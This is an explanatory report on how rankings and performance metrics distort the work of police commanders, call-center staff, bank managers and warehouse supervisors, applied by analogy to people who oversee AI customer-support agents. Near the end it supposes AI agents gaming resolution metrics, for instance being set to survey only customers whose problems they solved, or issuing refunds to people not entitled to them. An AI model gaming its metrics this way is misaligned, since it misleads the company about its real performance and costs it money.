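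Altered crime reports are hard to study because researchers usually see only the altered version. Eckhouse found an exception in reports of rape. Police can declare a reported crime "unfounded", meaning they concluded it didn't happen, and the FBI's data include these decisions. Because many people wrongly believe that false reports of rape are common, police can use the label on rapes more easily than on other crimes. After departments adopted CompStat, the share of reported rapes declared unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 6.8%.

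Better record-keeping could have produced the same rise, but it should also have affected other crimes. Eckhouse found no clear change in the share of car thefts or murders that police declared unfounded. Her estimate probably captures only a small part of the manipulation, since the national data don't show robberies that officers record as lost property.

Altered reports can also hide danger from the people who rely on them. In 2002, police under pressure to show weekly reductions in crime recorded a series of sexual assaults in one New York neighborhood as trespassing and other minor offenses. Nobody noticed the pattern until the attacker was in custody and confessed, and by then he had become bolder. The department's leaders may have had no tolerance for such a risk, but they could not see it in the reports they received.

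Recorded serious crime did not fall after departments adopted CompStat. Manipulation can't easily explain this result, because hiding crimes would make the figures fall. But if CompStat led some departments to record crimes more completely, the extra reports could have masked a real reduction. Departments also chose when to adopt CompStat, and Eckhouse can't fully rule out that some other local change, such as a new political direction, came at the same time.

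### What retired officers remember

In March 2012, Eterno and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 4,069 retired NYPD officers and received 1,962 responses. They analyzed the 1,770 from officers who had retired since 1981 and gave a usable retirement year. The table shows how many knew of crime reports changed to make the numbers look better, and how they rated pressures from management on a scale from 1 to 10.

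| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Pressure to lower index crime | Pressure to downgrade index crimes | Pressure to report accurately | Pressure to obey legal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 4.46 | 3.77 | 5.25 | 6.35 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 5.45 | 4.16 | 5.75 | 6.59 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 6.36 | 5.63 | 5.28 | 5.95 |

Nearly a third of the officers who retired before CompStat already knew of altered reports. Most of the increase in that share appears among those who retired eight or more years after CompStat began. In its early years, officers felt more pressure both to lower crime and to report it accurately. Pressure for accuracy then returned to its old level, while pressure to lower crime kept growing. Pressure to obey legal and constitutional rules did not clearly change at first, and its later fall of 0.64 points was modest, given how widely individual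 answers varied.

Sparrow offers a reason the damage might come late. When crime is very high, better policing can reduce it greatly, and pressure for lower numbers can do some good. Once police have made the reductions they can, manipulating the numbers becomes the easiest way to satisfy the same pressure. He compares the continued pressure to a power screwdriver that keeps turning after the screw is tight.

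The timing is less certain than it appears from the first column. Officers who had retired since 1994 were asked to describe only the years from 1994 on, so those in the middle group had at most about seven years to learn of an altered report, while those in the last group had between eight and 18. If officers had a steady 10% chance each year of learning of one, 34% would know of a case after four years and 75% after 13. Longer exposure alone could explain the jump from 34.5% to 55.5%. The ratings of pressure are better evidence of a late change, since they don't build up over the years in the same way.

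These are also recollections, some more than 20 years old, from people who had volunteered to stay on a department contact list. Eterno and colleagues argue that such volunteers would tend to favor the department. Officers who reported more pressure to downgrade crimes were much more likely to know of altered reports, but resentment of superiors might have led some officers to report both.

Hospital records give some independent support. Emergency room visits for assault in New York rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Changes in how hospitals classified injuries could explain part of the difference.

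### Supervisors who reviewed the reports

In New York, a supervisor reviews each crime report before it becomes final, much as the support manager reviews refund requests. In 2011, the police commissioner appointed a committee of former prosecutors to examine how the department audited its crime statistics. In its 2013 report, which Eterno and colleagues quote, the committee noted that "egregious" errors persisted in some precincts despite this review. The committee thought this might mean that reports were "not meaningfully or at least proficiently reviewed at the precinct level" or, at worst, that the supervisors were complicit.

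These explanations correspond to poor detection and greater tolerance, and the direction of the errors could help tell them apart. Careless supervisors should miss errors in both directions, including minor crimes recorded as serious ones, while complicit supervisors should mainly let through errors that make their precinct look safer.

Poor review seems to have made crime figures unreliable in Washington, DC. After federal officials accused the city's police of manipulating the figures, the inspector general examined the data for 2015 through 2025. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, reported that the investigation found a prolonged failure of the department's checks but did not indicate fraud or intent. In 2013, the department had dissolved an independent unit that reviewed the statistics. Without it, misclassified reports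 and incomplete explanations could pass through approval uncorrected. The inspector general recommended a permanent independent group of trained reviewers with the authority to send reports back to officers.

### Stops that nobody checked for legality

CompStat also counted what officers did, including how often they stopped people on the street. Between 2002 and 2011, the NYPD's recorded stops rose from about 97,000 to 686,000 a year, although reported crime fell. An officer may legally stop someone only on reasonable suspicion of a crime. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* (2013), a federal court held the city liable for violating the constitutional rights of the people its officers stopped, including their right to equal treatment regardless of race.

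The judge found that the department had increased stops by pressing commanders at CompStat meetings, who then pressed their managers and officers. When leaders discussed the quality of stops, they meant whether the stops took place where and when crime was happening. Officers' monthly activity forms had a column for the number of stops but nothing about the grounds for them, so an illegal stop helped an officer's evaluation as much as a legal one.

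The commander's position closely resembles that of a supervisor whose dashboard counts an agent's completed actions. In the approval threshold model, a commander gained r from each extra stop. He bore almost none of the loss, because it fell on the person stopped and nobody above him checked for it. With k near zero, the threshold is so high that almost any stop is worth making to him.

The case contains evidence of both greater tolerance of illegal stops and missing information about them. An officer in Brooklyn secretly recorded a sergeant telling a shift that they could always work out the legal grounds afterwards, and that a stop which led nowhere still counted. That sergeant was evidently willing to accept such stops. Other commanders may never have seen the information needed to recognize one. An expert for the plaintiffs classed about 200,000 stops over eight and a half years as apparently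 unjustified, roughly 6% of those he analyzed. The judge considered this an undercount, partly because the expert had to rely on the forms officers filled out about their own stops. In 2009, 36% of those forms did not name a suspected crime.

The ruling isn't enough to isolate the effect of CompStat. The system had existed for eight years before the steep rise in stops began, and the department's leaders wanted more stops as a matter of policy. The meetings gave them an effective way to increase stops. In the survey of retired officers, the share who reported heavy pressure to make stops rose from 9% among those who retired before CompStat to 35% among the most recent retirees.

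The remedies addressed the missing information. The court ordered an independent monitor. Prison Legal News reported that NYPD officials would also review more fully whether stops were constitutional, and that patrol officers in several precincts would wear body cameras for a year.

### The case for CompStat

An article in *City Journal*, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, defends CompStat. It credits the system with a 77% fall in crime and points out that homicides, which are very hard to hide, fell by just as much. Misdemeanors also fell, though they should have risen if police were relabeling felonies on a large scale. The NYPD audited 47,510 crime reports in 2009, up from 29,277 in 1999, and the share of misclassified crimes fell from 4.4% in 2000 to 1.5% in 2009. The department confirmed 11 cases of intentional misreporting between 2002 and the article's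 publication, and four commanders lost their posts.

These figures make it unlikely that manipulation produced most of New York's crime decline. They are harder to reconcile with the retired officers' answers, because the audited error rate fell in the same years that more officers learned of altered reports. Both can be true if many officers heard about the same few cases, or if the audits missed much of the manipulation, since an audit that starts from written reports will not find a robbery that an officer declined to record.

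The article also criticizes an earlier questionnaire that Eterno and Silverman sent to retired officers ranked captain or above. It objects that the published results gave no comparison with captains who had retired before CompStat, and that respondents might only have heard about a case. The later survey of 1,770 officers included that comparison and asked about personal knowledge. The published survey acknowledges that such knowledge could still come from someone else.

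Even a genuine fall in crime may have causes other than CompStat. Kapustin and colleagues report that murder rates fell by 80% to 90% in New York and Los Angeles over 30 years, while Chicago's ended close to where it began. The three cities had broadly similar policing strategies, and differences in police numbers or poverty don't appear to explain the gap. This is consistent with New York having benefited from running its meetings more seriously, but three cities are too few to establish this. Pasha, Kroll and Ash studied small and medium-sized cities over 14 years and found some reduction in crime with CompStat. But crime already seemed to be following a different path in the cities that adopted it. Black people, especially juveniles, also faced a higher risk of arrest after adoption.

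New York's crime figures are still disputed. In October 2026, the NYPD (2026) announced the fewest shootings and murders on record for the first nine months of a year, and a fall of nearly 7% in major crime. A few weeks earlier, the city council had questioned the department about how it collects and audits its data. ABC7 New York's *NYC Council to question NYPD on how crime data is collected* (2026) noted that felony assaults rose by 3.1% in August while major crime overall fell. Hall's *Reality Check* (2026) warned that the city's figures change after their release and that crime may be worse than the first announcement suggests. Commanders therefore have to explain last week's numbers when those numbers may still change.

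### Separating pressure from information

CompStat both gives leaders more information and puts more pressure on commanders, so studies of its adoption can't show which causes the harm. *The unintended consequences of accountability* (Ahmed, Latif and Vyborny, 2021) separates the two in Lahore, Pakistan. Police there must formally register a reported crime before they can investigate it, and politicians press them to keep the number of registered crimes low. When an election changed the governing party, police stations in areas where the new government had more support came under greater pressure. Registered crimes fell by about 6% with an average increase in that support.

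The stations were introducing a database in which a receptionist logged each complaint before a police officer decided whether to register it, so the researchers could check whether crime itself had fallen. Under greater pressure, officers were less likely to register logged complaints. More reports of property crime were also reclassified as lost property, which doesn't count as crime. If better policing had reduced crime, staffing and response times probably would have changed, but they didn't.

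The database itself increased the number of registered crimes by about a third once a station started using it, and it reduced the influence of political pressure on registration. Still, police failed to register 74% of the violent crimes in the database. Officers could ignore a complaint even when there was a record of it, perhaps because few expected anyone to act on that record.

Information can also help commanders do their job. In early 2017, Chicago gave commanders in its most violent districts a crime analyst, more cameras and a better routine for daily planning, without adding officers or changing the strategy. Kapustin and colleagues estimate that shootings and violent felonies fell by 21% over the first three months, with no detectable rise in arrests, stops or uses of force. Some decline was likely anyway because violence had just surged in those districts, so the researchers compared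 the districts with similar areas elsewhere in the city. They disclose that their research center helped run the program, a potential conflict of interest.

### Crime counts, stop counts and ticket counts

CompStat distorted police work differently depending on whether leaders wanted a number to rise or fall. Commanders had a reason to hide or relabel crimes because leaders wanted recorded crime to fall. Leaders also wanted more stops, which gave commanders a reason to demand them without asking whether they were legal. A ranking by closed tickets resembles the count of stops, so the support manager would be more likely to approve doubtful refunds than to falsify the total. If her company added a count of wrong refunds, she would also have a number to keep down, and she might record a payment to the wrong customer as a gesture of goodwill.

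A refund is harder to hide than a robbery, because payment software normally records every transfer, while a police officer can decline to write a report. But the record doesn't show whether the transfer was correct. The company usually learns that from a complaint, which someone has to log and classify. The result from Lahore suggests that it matters whether that person's own standing depends on the number of complaints.

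The manager may also be less tempted to falsify. Eckhouse argues that people have more reason to manipulate a measure when the outcome is partly outside their control. A commander can't prevent every robbery, but the manager can often close more tickets honestly, for example by giving an agent clearer instructions. That advantage would shrink if her company expected her to beat her own record every month, since she would eventually run out of honest improvements.

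CompStat put pressure on commanders through its meetings as well as its numbers. Commanders had to explain their figures, in front of their peers, to people who could end their careers. The police evidence is therefore most relevant to companies whose executives go through the figures with each operator. A dashboard that a manager looks at alone probably has less effect than that evidence suggests.

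## Rankings in call centers and sales teams

Call centers count and time customer contacts much as the support manager's dashboard counts closed tickets, so they resemble her situation more than police work does. Researchers have also tested rankings in ordinary workplaces, without the threats to careers that came with CompStat. Some of those rankings raised productivity and others lowered it.

### What call centers measure

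Average handle time is the average length of a call, including the time an employee spends entering notes. First-contact resolution is the share of problems that a company solves without the customer getting in touch again. A quality score comes from customer surveys or from a reviewer who listens to calls. *Making the Right Call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2023) describes a Dutch telephone company that called back randomly chosen customers and asked how likely they were to recommend it. An employee's score was the share of customers who answered 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the share who answered 6 or lower.

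Handle time is easy to manipulate. Suppose an employee takes 60 calls a day that average 6 minutes, and ten of them last 15 minutes each. If she transfers those ten to a colleague after one minute, her average falls to 3.7 minutes, but the customers have to explain their problems again and the company saves nothing. Hanging up on them after one minute would lower her average by the same amount.

A call center worker can end a difficult call with a refund the customer isn't entitled to. If her time costs the company $0.50 a minute, a $40 refund that shortens a call by 10 minutes saves $5 in labor, for a net loss of $35.

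| Shortcut | Handle time | First-contact resolution | Customer survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring a difficult call | Better | Worse if the customer has to call again | Probably worse |
| Hanging up early | Better | Worse if the customer calls back | Worse |
| Giving an unjustified refund | Better | Better | Better |

Adding resolution and customer satisfaction to a ranking by speed would discourage agents from transferring customers or hanging up on them, but it could encourage them to give unjustified refunds. The support manager would have to check separately whether customers were entitled to their refunds.

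Katrina Brooker reported in Fortune in 2001 that staff at Gateway, an American computer maker, lost their monthly bonuses if they spent more than 13 minutes talking to a customer. To keep calls short, some hung up or pretended that the line was faulty. Others sent customers new parts or whole computers at the company's expense.

Employees can also improve a measure by refusing what the customer asks for. The internet provider AOL paid staff bonuses for persuading callers not to cancel their subscriptions, and some staff kept customers subscribed against their wishes. In 2005, AOL agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle an investigation by New York's attorney general. Both cases involved financial incentives, so neither shows how a ranking would affect employees without them.

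### False claims when checks stop

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyzes an experiment at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for charitable donations. Employees earned more if they reported more pledges, and were paid before any donations arrived, so they could profit by inventing pledges. To deter this, headquarters phoned some of the donors back. Each week it told employees and their supervisors about any bad pledges and deducted those pledges from the employees' pay.

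In 1994, the company secretly varied how many of these checks employees could notice. At four of its 16 sites, it checked 25% of pledges but reported only some of the results, and at times none. After a week with no reports, a site had about three more suspicious pledges for every 100 that checked out, compared with an overall average of two. (A pledge was suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, for example, or if the supposed donor denied having made it.)

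At the first site to receive no reports, 16 of 39 employees made more suspicious claims the next week, compared with 24 of 117 at the other three sites. The number of pledges that donors canceled did not surge there, so bad luck doesn't easily explain the increase. But most employees did not exploit the lack of checks, and the typical employee made almost no suspicious claims at any point.

An operator who reports how many problems her agent solved could similarly inflate that number if nobody asks the customers. However, supervisors at the call sites also stopped seeing the bad pledges, so weaker supervision may explain some of the extra cheating, in addition to employees' sense that nobody was checking.

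Competition for pay can also lead to cheating. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, studied more than 80 workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Workers whose pay depended on their performance relative to others produced more than those on a fixed wage, but they also cheated and sabotaged their coworkers considerably more. An unexpected bonus substantially reduced the misconduct. Some people in laboratory experiments cheated for rank alone, but in this call center a higher rank also brought more money.

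### Field studies of rankings

The most favorable result comes from a German warehouse. In *Tournaments without Prizes*, Blanes i Vidal and Nossol followed about 65 workers who collected goods for customers' orders and whose pay rose with each item. In November 2001, their pay slips began to show each worker's own rank privately. Management said it would not use the ranks, and the workers had little reason to hope for promotion, since only two of 207 had been promoted from the job in ten years.

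Productivity rose by 6.8%, about as much as the company could have expected from paying workers 16% more per item. More than a third of the increase came before anyone had seen a rank, when workers knew only that their performance now counted toward one. They were probably trying to rank higher, since they had not yet learned anything new about their ability. The study had no control group, but productivity had not risen in the same way a year earlier.

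Mistakes rose to about 21% above July's level in the first month and then returned to roughly normal. The evidence that quality recovered is fairly weak, because the company recorded mistakes only once a month for a few dozen workers. The estimates are compatible with a November mistake rate anywhere from 8% below July's level to 45% above it. The company traced customers' complaints to the worker responsible and could deduct pay for them. A company that can't trace a wrong refund to the person who approved it may see a larger or longer decline in quality.

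Iwan Barankay (2012) ran a three-year experiment with 1,754 furniture salespeople who had all been receiving their rank privately. Sales rose by 11% among those who stopped receiving it, although rank had never affected their pay. In *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, Barankay also studied people doing small jobs online. Those who learned their rank were less productive and less likely to return for more work than those who did not.

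In a trucking company, the same ranking seemed to help at some sites and hurt at others. In *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices*, Blader, Gartenberg and Prat (2015) randomly assigned 143 sites, with about 5,000 drivers in total, to post drivers' scores with names, post them with ID numbers, or post nothing. Some sites had already started a program to encourage teamwork. Posting names improved fuel efficiency by 4.5% at sites without the program and worsened it by 10.7% at sites with it. Across all sites, the effects canceled out. Posting ID numbers made no clear difference.

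The company had chosen which sites started the teamwork program first, so other differences between the sites might explain part of the contrast. The statistical evidence was also stronger for the harm at teamwork sites than for the benefit elsewhere. The company's managers stopped posting the scores as soon as they saw the results, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Performance management and workplace culture*.

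Telling employees how they compare with others may add nothing to telling them their own results. *Nudging the Nudger* (House, Lacetera and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 694 customer service employees at government offices in Ontario, whose job included asking visitors to register as organ donors. Some received only a reminder by email, while others also learned how many people they had signed up. This feedback raised registrations by 25% compared with the reminder alone. Adding the regional average and the level reached by the top fifth of employees had no further effect.

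### Why the results differ

House and colleagues could separate the effect of feedback from that of comparison because the employees probably hadn't known their own numbers. The German workers already knew from their pay slips how much they produced, so only the comparison with others was new. A manager who introduces a dashboard might credit the ranking for an improvement that would have come from showing each operator only her own results.

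The workers also differed in what they could do about a poor rank. The German workers could essentially improve only by working faster. Barankay's salespeople sold several brands, and he found that removing ranks had a larger effect where they had more scope to switch between brands. Someone who did worse than expected with one brand could put more effort into another.

Relationships with coworkers also affect how people respond to public rankings. Ashraf (2021) told workers at a sweater factory their ranks either privately or publicly. Private ranks did not change productivity on average, but public ranks reduced it because workers who had been outperforming their friends slowed down. Similar motives may explain why the best quarter of drivers at the trucking company's teamwork sites drove less efficiently once their names were posted.

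People's attitudes to risk may also affect how they respond to rankings. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* describes experiments with students and factory workers in which ranking improved performance among those who were sufficiently tolerant of risk. If supervisors are similar, a dashboard may most affect those who were already more willing to approve a doubtful action.

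Clemens and Sauermann's study suggests that a target motivates people mainly when they can reach it. In 2011, the Dutch telephone company began paying some of its call center staff a bonus of up to 12% of their wages if their customer survey scores passed set thresholds. The bonus did not change the average score. It raised scores by 5.7 points out of 100 among employees who already had above-average scores for their circumstances, while scores among the rest fell by 4 points, though that drop could be chance. Calls also became about 25 seconds longer. The bonus depended on fixed thresholds, not a ranking, but people near the bottom of a ranking might similarly decide that they can't reach the top.

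Findings that rankings increase effort apply poorly to people who supervise AI agents. A warehouse worker can rise in a ranking by walking faster, but the support manager can't make Agent A work harder by working harder herself. To raise its rank, she can improve its instructions, which is useful, or loosen its permissions and approve its requests faster. The German result is therefore better evidence that people want to rise in a private ranking with no financial reward than that ranking operators would benefit a company.

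### What Wells Fargo's managers tolerated

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to sell more products, opened accounts that customers had not authorized. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) examined the managers who supervised these employees. Lawyers working for the bank's independent directors conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for the report.

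The division that ran the branches circulated daily and monthly "Motivator" reports, which ranked sales down to the district level. Witnesses recalled that some managers "lived and died by" them. In 2007, Shelley Freeman, who ran the Los Angeles region, emailed her staff that they ranked 15th. The region had reached 99% of one sales goal and 93% of another, and she wrote that she hated numbers starting with 9.

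Managers also had a warning sign, because the bank tracked the share of new checking and savings accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum. An unfunded account suggests that the customer may not have wanted it, though it doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. As the sales goals became harder to meet, the funded share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

Some managers accepted this openly. Pam Conboy, who ran the Arizona region, took it from last place to first in two years. She told a district manager to keep the share of funded accounts above the bank's guideline of 87.5%, but also reminded the manager of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". That comes close to stating an approval threshold, under which one account in eight could be empty because aiming for fewer would reduce sales. According to many witnesses, Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible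 for the sales goals, thought it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one.

It is less clear that these managers knowingly accepted fraud. The directors found that the division's leaders did not adequately consider that low-quality accounts might be unauthorized. The leaders evidently tolerated empty accounts, which probably made them worse at detecting unauthorized ones. Once they treated empty accounts as a normal by-product of selling, which they called "slippage", a rise in their number no longer looked like a reason to investigate.

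Executives also misread the number of dismissals. In 2013, they learned that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's employees each year for sales violations, and they welcomed the figure as proof that the vast majority behaved well. But it included only employees the bank had caught. If the bank caught one offender in five, 5% of the division's employees were breaking the rules each year.

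The bank mostly punished junior employees. It dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations before the September 2016 settlements. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people above branch manager lost their jobs or resigned after an investigation into sales violations. Managers often promoted people for high sales. Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the division, presented Conboy as a model, and other regional leaders went to study her methods. The board dismissed Conboy, Freeman, Raphaelson and the division's chief risk officer in February 2017, and later confirmed that it had cause to dismiss Tolstedt.

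Managers responded to the rankings differently. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast, repeatedly argued for changing the sales goals and took her concerns to the bank's chief risk officer. Tolstedt told her to stop talking to people outside the division. In Los Angeles, John Sotoodeh put pressure on his staff, like his predecessor, Freeman, but he also considered customers' experience when recognizing employees. The share of funded accounts there was below the division's average until 2009 and consistently above it afterwards.

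### Separating rankings from quotas and pay

Wells Fargo combined rankings with sales quotas, bonuses and the threat of dismissal, so the case can't show the effect of the rankings alone. It offers some evidence that bonuses were not the main cause of the misconduct. In early 2012, a branch employee who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter in bonuses, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The lawyers reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had been dismissed or had resigned. Those employees often blamed sales goals and pressure from managers, but seldom mentioned bonuses. The directors acknowledged that pressure is a more sympathetic excuse than greed, but thought other evidence supported the employees' account.

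The quotas worked partly like a ranking. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The goals also rose each year and were based on past sales that included many low-quality accounts. A region that had sold accounts nobody wanted therefore had to sell even more the following year.

The best evidence about the rankings comes from managers' judgments. In 2012, Freeman wrote that in her experience rankings fostered "more bad behavior than good behavior" and apologized for having emphasized them. The bank discontinued the Motivator reports in 2014, after regional leaders complained that they created a culture of shaming. But the share of funded accounts had already begun to recover in 2013, the year the bank lowered its sales goals and the Los Angeles Times reported on the misconduct. The rankings probably added to the pressure, but the timing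 doesn't show how much.

Adding measures of quality did not stop the cheating. From 2010, district managers' bonuses depended partly on the share of accounts that were funded. Some employees moved money between a customer's accounts to make a new one look funded. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that might have been unauthorized and funded in this way. Employees also entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't survey customers who might give a low score. Those in one branch removed at least 192 customers' numbers this way.

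An operator could do something similar with an AI agent, for example by programming it to survey only customers whose problems it had solved. Managers might find it harder to blame misconduct on a few bad individuals, because copies of an agent share its faults. But they could still blame a badly worded instruction or the vendor, and leave the target in place.

### Paying AI agents by resolution

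Some vendors now also price their AI support agents by measures like those used in call centers. An agent's resolution rate is the share of conversations in which it solves the customer's problem. Its containment and deflection rates count every conversation that ends without a human representative taking part, even if the customer gave up. Companies sometimes treat contained conversations as resolved.

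In 2025, the software company Intercom charged $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolved. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped, or left without asking for more help. Zendesk charged between $1.50 and $2 per resolution, and used an AI model to judge whether a conversation was resolved once it had been inactive for 72 hours. Salesforce had launched its agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not they solved the problem.

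Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations under terms like Intercom's. In 350 the customer confirms that it helped, in another 350 the customer leaves without saying, and in the remaining 300 the customer reaches a human. The dashboard shows a resolution rate of 70%. If one in five of the silent customers gave up, the true rate is 63%, and the company has paid $69.30 for 70 conversations the agent didn't resolve. Phoning a sample of the silent customers would reveal such failures, much as the call-backs revealed invented pledges.

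Paying by resolution gives vendors a good reason to build agents that solve more problems, but a vendor earns nothing when its agent correctly passes a doubtful refund to a human. The buyer also has an incentive to let the agent finish, which saves $5.01 if a human would cost $6 per conversation. For a $100 refund, that saving covers the expected loss from errors at an error rate of up to about 5%. A manager who bears only half of that loss would accept a rate of up to 10%.

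Klarna, a payments company, is one of two companies that have publicly reversed decisions based on such savings. In 2024, it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people and had cut the time to resolve a request from 11 minutes to under two. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

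Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to handle them. The bank then reversed the cuts and admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant factors.

In both cases, managers relied too heavily on savings or call volumes, but neither case shows that they knowingly accepted a specific risk of error for the sake of speed, and neither company attributed its decision to a ranking. The risk may be greater with agents that can pay customers, such as the AWS agents that process refunds. An agent that answers questions can raise its resolution rate only by helping customers or making them give up. An agent that issues refunds can also raise it by paying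 people who aren't entitled to the money, and those customers have no reason to complain.

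## Automated performance management in warehouses and delivery work

In many warehouses and delivery services, software partly determines how hard staff are pressed, whereas Wells Fargo's managers could largely decide this for themselves. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD working paper, defines algorithmic management as the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally did. The software can assign work, time it, compare workers and issue warnings.

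A company could manage the people who supervise AI agents in the same way. For example, it might program its dashboard to let any agent issue refunds without human approval after closing 5,000 tickets. The support manager would then no longer decide when agents can do this, but she might still be held responsible for the refunds.

### What Amazon's software leaves to managers

The most detailed account of such a system is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon's warehouses by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which oversees labor policy. The staff interviewed 135 current and former workers, and Amazon supplied 285 documents. Workers who volunteered to talk may have had worse experiences than most, so their accounts are better evidence that such experiences occur than of how common they are.

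Amazon tracks how many items each worker handles per hour (the "rate"), the seconds between items, and the worker's inactive time. Workers who packed small items told the committee's staff that they had to finish 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds. Many could also see how they compared with others. One manager told a packer in a message that she ranked 8th of 63 that morning.

Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. It told the committee that each week it compares workers who do the same job at the same site, and that it may discipline the slowest 5%. If 1,000 workers all became 20% faster, 50 of them would still be in the slowest 5%. If they were all equally good and their speeds differed only by luck, each would have a 92% chance of being in that group at least once in 50 weeks. In 2020, the rule applied only to workers at or below half the expected rate, which would exempt most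 of the workers in these examples. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

Under a rule like this, managers don't have to judge whether the pace is safe. They mostly decide which excuses to accept. In December 2023, one worker explained that his 48 minutes of idle time came from several trips to the restroom. His manager excused the 14 minutes he had spent walking there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34. Amazon starts counting idle time at 30 minutes, so he would have avoided the warning if his manager had excused five more.

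Managers may also use a central rule as a reason not to use their own judgment. Labor Notes' *'Delay, Deny, Discipline' Is Amazon's Real Pregnancy Policy, Workers Say* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a pregnant worker who felt lightheaded and asked for a seat. According to the lawsuit, her manager refused because she had no formal accommodation, and said that if he gave her a chair he would have to give everybody one.

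Amazon measures its managers too. At several sites, low-level managers had to question the slowest workers every shift, and one manager said her superiors confronted her if she didn't. Managers also had to explain to site and regional leaders why a warehouse had missed its output goals. Like precinct commanders under CompStat, they were accountable to their superiors for a number, while others faced most of the danger.

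Some managers used their remaining discretion to take more risk. Workers can stop a conveyor belt in an emergency, but one recalled managers shouting at whoever had pressed the button and ordering the belt back on. Another said managers threatened to write up workers for throwing boxes, then threw boxes themselves when the warehouse got busy. These managers apparently knew the rule and broke it to keep up with volume, which suggests they tolerated more risk rather than failed to notice it. But the accounts don't show whether managers would have behaved better without rankings or output goals.

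Removing one automated rule may not remove the pressure behind it. When Amazon paused warnings for slow work in March 2020, managers issued more warnings for attendance, behavior and safety. The pandemic could have caused some of that increase, since it disrupted attendance and brought new safety rules.

### Amazon's studies of speed and injury

Injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. To find out why, the company started Project Soteria, which analyzed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It found that pausing discipline for slow work had helped, and that each extra 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work. Existing injuries could explain part of that increase, since people in pain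 work more slowly.

The team asked to keep the pause while it continued its research, and to test more generous time off. According to the team's August 2020 report, leaders turned down both requests because they wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. When Amazon resumed discipline that October, it adopted a smaller proposal to limit discipline to the slowest 3% of workers, but it later returned to 5%.

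Soteria then calculated how fast people could work without raising the injury rate. For workers who pick items from shelves, the answer was 341 items an hour, up from 282, provided that Amazon also made several other changes, including full staffing and much more unpaid time off. In a calculation like this, headquarters chooses an acceptable likelihood of injury and finds the highest output compatible with it, which sets an approval threshold for thousands of people at once. A line manager who received only the figure of 341 could not tell that it was safe only under those conditions. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

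In 2022, Soteria proposed adding a pause of 10 to 15 seconds between the shelves that robots bring to workers. Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries, and suggested that slower workers might have greater "frailty". It recommended against the trial, and Amazon dropped it.

The two teams' findings could both be true. Skilled workers may be faster and safer than others, even if any given worker becomes less safe when a manager raises her target. Core AI acknowledged that it had no data on targets and couldn't follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether slow work had led to injuries or injuries had slowed people down. The pandemic also weakened Soteria's main evidence, because it changed many things in the warehouses at once.

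Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could handle 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift before the risk of back injury became too high. Pickers averaged 2,398. The team proposed software that would stop assigning items to anyone working too fast and tell them to take a break.

Elderwand estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19.1%. The limit would cut the average number of items by the same percentage, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to work. But the study also estimated that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every 100 extra items, which implies that handling 458 fewer items would lower the risk by only about 3% to 4%.

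Amazon ran a preliminary test, which the team had designed to measure disruption to operations and which was too small to detect a change in injuries. The company told the committee that it abandoned the limit because the software could not enforce it. The committee replied that Amazon could have lowered its expected rates instead.

### Amazon's reply and the injury figures

Amazon called the premise of the Senate report "fundamentally flawed". It argued that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as the company got faster, and that Soteria's analysis was inaccurate. Glenn Spencer of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also defended the company, citing a 28% fall in its rate of recordable injuries between 2019 and 2023. (Recordable injuries are those that need more than first aid or keep someone from normal work.)

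The Senate committee's own figures show nearly the same fall.

| Year | Amazon, injuries per 100 workers | All US warehouses with at least 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

But 2019 was an unusually bad year, and Amazon's injury rate had fallen by only about 10% since 2017. Amazon prefers to compare itself with large warehouses, but it employs nearly 80% of the people who work in them, so the comparison is mostly with its own warehouses. Its rate was nearly double that of all other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023, though some of that gap may reflect differences in size or in the kind of work.

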